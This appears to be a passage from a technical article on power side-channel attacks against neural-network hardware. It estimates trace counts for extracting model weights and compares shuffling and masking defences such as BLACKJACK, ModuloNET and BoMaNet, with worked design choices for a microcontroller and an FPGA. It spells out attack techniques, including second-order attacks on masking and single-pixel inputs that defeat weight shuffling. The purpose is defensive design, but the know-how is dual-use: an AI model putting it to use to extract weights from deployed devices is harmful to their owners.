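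These are estimates, and no one has demonstrated the attack. The estimates assume that the larger network leaks as much per multiplication as the small one, and that the other multiplications behave like unrelated noise. The second assumption is doubtful when the chip shuffles its neurons, because every neuron multiplies the same pixels. The attacker would see a blend of the weights that different neurons apply to one pixel, and would have to separate them and match each one to its neuron, which could take many more traces.

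The rate of 1,000 traces a second is also too high for this network. At roughly 87 cycles per multiplication, estimated from the BLACKJACK timings, one run takes 0.36 seconds on a 24 MHz chip. Recording 6.6 million runs would take about four weeks, and recording 145,000 would take about 15 hours, unless the attacker can reset the chip right after the first multiplication.

An attacker who controls the input can also get around shuffling of the weights. If every pixel except one is 0, the neuron's final sum is that pixel times its weight, plus a constant, whatever order the chip used. The sum also appears at the same point in every run if the chip processes the neurons in a fixed order. Repeating a 100-trace attack for each of the 768 pixels would take 76,800 traces, the same number as the attack that adds up all the readings. Shuffling the neurons makes this harder because the attacker no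 longer knows which neuron a sum belongs to.

### What the experiments cover

Ganesan and colleagues tested shuffling on 16 weights with between one and 16 counters. With one counter, which means no shuffling, the attack found the weights within 30 traces. With more counters, wrong guesses still scored higher than the right ones after 200 traces and, according to a footnote, after 1,000. All these runs used precomputed orders, not the BLACKJACK circuit.

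The team also rebuilt the digit-recognition network from the weights guessed in the attack. It classified 11.7% of the digits correctly, compared with 92.9% for the original and 10% for random guessing. The attack failed, but the trace-count rule also predicts this failure. With 16 equally likely positions, an attack on one slot should take 30 × 16² = 7,680 traces, far more than the team collected.

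An attack that adds the 16 readings together should have worked with about 30 × 16 = 480 traces. The 1,000 traces the team recorded might have been enough to test whether its count of orders measures security, but the paper doesn't report such an attack.

The team also checked the circuit with CocoAlma, a tool that searches hardware designs for side-channel leaks, and found none. This is good evidence that the circuit doesn't leak the order while choosing it. The processor then uses the chosen index to calculate a memory address, and this step may still leak the order.

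Brosch and colleagues shuffled a network in software and concluded that an attack would not be feasible in a reasonable time. According to Puškáč and colleagues, Brosch's team estimated that attacking a network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons would take about 47 million measurements. Counting the possible orders for ten neurons with 15 weights each would give 15! × 10!, or about 5 × 10¹⁸. The estimate of 47 million is much more believable, but collecting that many measurements is feasible. It would take 13 hours at 1,000 traces a second, and the BarraCUDA team recorded 20 million traces from a far more complex chip.

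There seems to be no published independent test of BLACKJACK. Puškáč and colleagues call it "secure and efficient", but their own experiments concern shuffling in software. Other low-overhead defences for neural networks have proved vulnerable when people other than their designers attacked them. For example, *Double Strike* (2026) reports breaking MACPruning, which skips some pixels at random.

### When the attacker can read the order

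All of these estimates assume that the order stays hidden, which it didn't with software division.

A random starting point is especially easy for an attacker to work out. For AES it leaves only 16 possible orders, and each of the 16 steps leaks a little information about which one the chip is using. The attacker can combine all of this information, because trying 16 candidates takes almost no work. On a real microcontroller, Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues found AES with a random starting point as easy to attack as AES with no protection. With a fully random order, the attacker can't try every candidate, so the information is harder to combine.

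They also found that the order leaks even if the chip generates it in complete secrecy. Each register on their chip used a slightly different amount of power, so a power reading revealed something about which register, and therefore which key byte, was in use. They first had to train the attack on a chip whose key and order they knew.

BLACKJACK allows far more orders than choosing a random starting point does, but its orders follow a pattern that could help an attacker. At any moment only 16 indices can come next, and an attacker who has worked out the earlier ones knows which 16. In a neuron with 768 weights, these 16 indices start out 48 apart, so their addresses may be easy to distinguish. This needs to be tested on a real chip.

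In *Bitslice Masking and Improved Shuffling*, Azouaoui, Bronchain and colleagues (2022) ran shuffled, masked code on an ARM Cortex-M3 and trained an attack with full knowledge of the random numbers. With four operations to shuffle, the attack recovered the order completely, so shuffling gave no protection. With 16 operations, shuffling should have reduced the information each share leaked by a factor of 16, but it reduced it by only 8%.

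Azouaoui and colleagues note that an attacker without a training device would do worse. But microcontrollers are cheap and widely available, so a designer should assume that a serious attacker can buy one to train on.

### Second-order attacks on masking

In a second-order attack, the attacker takes the reading for each of the two shares, subtracts its average over all the traces, and multiplies the two results.

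Suppose a one-bit secret is split into two shares, and a share of 1 draws one unit more power than a share of 0. After the attacker subtracts the average, each share's measurement is +½ or −½, plus noise. If the secret is 0, the shares are equal and the product of the two measurements averages +¼. If the secret is 1, the shares differ and the product averages −¼. The attacker can then run an ordinary correlation attack on the products.

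The multiplication also compounds the noise. If each reading has a noise variance of σ², the number of traces is proportional to 4σ² without masking and to 16σ⁴ + 8σ² with it. Masking therefore makes the attack 4σ² + 2 times as hard:

| Noise variance σ² | How much harder two shares make the attack |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 times |
| 1 | 6 times |
| 10 | 42 times |
| 100 | 402 times |

Two shares add little protection on a chip with little noise. On a low-noise test board, a second-order attack broke MaskedNet with only about 18 times as many traces as an attack on the unmasked version needed.

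Shuffling multiplies the number of traces an attacker needs by the same factor at any noise level, provided the order of operations stays hidden. But hiding the order also requires noise. Azouaoui and colleagues conclude that neither masking nor shuffling can be secure without a minimum amount of physical noise, and Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues write that shuffling can amplify noise but not create it.

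Masked hardware can also leak in ways its designers didn't plan for. Puškáč and colleagues cite later work that they say broke a masked design like ModuloNET through power leakage caused by heat.

### Combining masking and shuffling

The extended BoMaNet paper makes a masked accelerator start each layer at a random neuron, which takes only 16 extra LUTs and 10 extra flip-flops. Dubey and colleagues count 1,024 possible starting points and use the p² rule to estimate that a second-order attack becomes about a million times as hard. If the attacker adds up the readings from all the neurons, the factor drops to about 1,024. If the starting point leaks, shuffling may add almost no protection.

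They claim in the introduction that the design has second-order security up to three million traces, but the results section describes only first-order tests of the shuffled design. One test looked for leaks in each trace's frequencies, because a shift in time changes these much less than it changes the readings at a given moment. It found none with two million traces. This is better evidence for the masking than for the shuffling, because masking alone should stop first-order leaks.

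Azouaoui and colleagues found that masking and shuffling protect better together when each set of shares is shuffled separately. Suppose a chip processes four values, each split into two shares. If it keeps each value's shares together and shuffles the four pairs, an attacker who picks a position at random finds the right pair one time in four. If it shuffles the first shares and the second shares independently, the attacker has to guess two positions and gets both right one time in 16.

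In general, shuffling n values while keeping each value's shares together makes the best attack n times as hard as it is against masking alone. Shuffling each of the d shares separately makes it nᵈ times as hard, if there is enough noise to hide the orders. The Cortex-M3 had too little noise, and Azouaoui and colleagues estimate that separate shuffling with eight shares and 16 values would make the attack about twice as hard there. With enough noise, the factor would be 16⁸, or more than four billion.

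The recommended approach is to mask first, then shuffle whatever is left. A 32-bit processor can perform 32 one-bit operations with a single instruction, so 128 masked ANDs become four groups of 32, and the program shuffles the order in which the groups run. Half-filling the registers to get eight groups of 16 gave worse protection for the same running time.

Adding shuffling to masking helps most when random numbers are slow to generate and there are many independent operations. For one setting with slow random numbers, Azouaoui and colleagues calculate that using 80 cycles per AND protects against about 2⁴⁰ traces with 128 ANDs, and about 2⁵⁰ with 512. When there are few operations, or when random numbers are fast to generate and the chip is noisy, extra shares are a better use of the time. Neural networks have thousands of independent multiplications per layer, so combining masking with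 shuffling should work well for them.

ModuloNET could shuffle its shares separately, because it already has one adder for each share. Each adder would go through the pixels in its own order, and the chip would need to read two weights per cycle instead of one. No published design seems to do this.

Attackers have broken software that combines masking with shuffling or random timing. Tillich and Herbst (2008), in *Attacking State-of-the-Art Software Countermeasures*, broke AES software that used masking and random timing. Ngo, Dubrova and Johansson (2023), in *A side-channel attack on a masked and shuffled software implementation of Saber*, attacked Saber, a key-exchange method designed to resist quantum computers. They trained neural networks to interpret the traces, and recovered the key for one session with 257 × N traces and the long-term secret key with 6,168 × N, where N is the number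 of times the attacker repeats each measurement. If 10 repeats were enough, the totals would be 2,570 and 61,680. The software used first-order masking, so an attacker had only two shares to combine.

### A worked choice for a microcontroller

A designer first has to estimate how many traces an attacker could collect. Changing a cipher's key regularly can limit this number, but a network's weights stay the same, as Dubey and colleagues point out. For a network, the limit is therefore the time the attacker has with the device divided by the time per run.

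Suppose the device is a 24 MHz ARM M0+ running the digit-recognition network, and the attacker has it for a week. The network must return an answer within half a second, and the protection can add at most 10% to energy use and 5% to chip area. At about 0.4 seconds per run, the attacker can collect 1.5 million traces.

| Option | Time per answer | Extra energy | Traces needed (estimate) | Time to record them |
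|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.36 s | none | 100 | 36 seconds |
| Ordinary software shuffling | 0.63 s | 76% | 100, because division reveals the order | 1 minute |
| Repaired software shuffling, weights only | up to 0.40 s | up to 10% | 76,800 | 8 hours |
| Repaired software shuffling, weights and neurons | about 0.40 s | about 10% | 9.8 million | 45 days |
| BLACKJACK | 0.37 s | 4% | 145,000 for the easiest weights, up to 9.8 million for the others | 15 hours to 6 weeks |
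| Masked software with two shares | 2.0 s | 450% | 1,800 | 1 hour |

The energy figures for software assume that average power stays the same. The masked software row uses the slowdown of 5.5 from the library by Athanasiou and colleagues, and assumes that a second-order attack is 18 times as hard as an attack without masking, as on MaskedNet. This rough guess suggests that masking would be a poor choice here even without the time limit. The masked weights would also take about 800 kilobytes of memory.

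On these numbers, the best option is the repaired software shuffle, applied to both the weights and the neurons. Puškáč and colleagues measured an overhead of 4% to 10% when shuffling only the weights on a faster chip, but also shuffling 128 neurons adds only 127 swaps per run. BLACKJACK uses less energy, and its 2.46% area overhead is within the limit, but it needs a new chip, and an attacker could recover its easiest weights within a day.

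The figure of 9.8 million traces holds only if the order stays hidden. Before relying on that figure, the designer should record traces with known orders, train a classifier on them, and test whether it can identify the order in new traces. If it can, the protection could fall to almost nothing, and masking with two shares wouldn't make up for the loss. The designer would then need a noisier chip, or one that disturbs the timing in hardware, as Stangherlin and Sachdev's processor does with clock skipping.

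### A worked choice for an FPGA accelerator

Suppose the device is an FPGA running a binarized network with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, one addition at a time. Dubey and colleagues took a week to record two million traces from BoMaNet, so it is reasonable to assume that an attacker with a week could record as many. The designer can accept at most 12,000 LUTs and flip-flops, 5% more latency and four times the energy.

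No one has published a trace count for the unprotected design. The closest figure comes from an attack on the RISC-V coprocessor's activation function, which succeeded with 6,000 traces when masking was off.

| Option | LUTs and flip-flops | Latency ratio | Traces needed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 2,958 | 1.00 | 6,000 |
| Random starting neuron | about 2,980 | 1.00 | 6,000 if the starting point leaks, 6 million if not |
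| ModuloNET | about 10,660 | 1.00 | 108,000 with a second-order attack |
| ModuloNET with a random starting neuron | about 10,690 | 1.00 | 108,000 if the starting point leaks, 110 million if not |
| BoMaNet with the faster adder and a random starting neuron | 16,233 | 1.03 | similar to the row above |

The second-order figures again use MaskedNet's factor of 18. A real product is likely to have more noise than the test board, which would make it harder to carry out the second-order attack and to read the starting point. ModuloNET passed a first-order leakage test with two million traces, but a second-order attack could still succeed within the budget.

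ModuloNET with a random starting neuron is the best choice that fits the area limit. The shuffling adds only about 26 LUTs and flip-flops, and an attacker would have to overcome both the masking and the shuffling. The designer should run a second-order test with the shuffling switched off to measure how much protection remains if the starting neuron leaks.

Energy use could rule this choice out, and ModuloNET has no published energy figure. If power grows in line with area, the energy ratio is about 3.6, just inside the limit. But the masked chip by Maji and colleagues used 5.5 times the energy with only 1.64 times the area, so the designer needs to measure a prototype's energy use before committing to masking.

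If masking uses too much energy, the designer could leave it out and run the neurons in a fully random order. Ganesan and colleagues say earlier hardware shufflers can only handle powers of two, but that would be enough to shuffle 1,024 neurons. An attack would still take about six million traces if the order stays hidden, and a fully random order is much harder to read than a random starting point.
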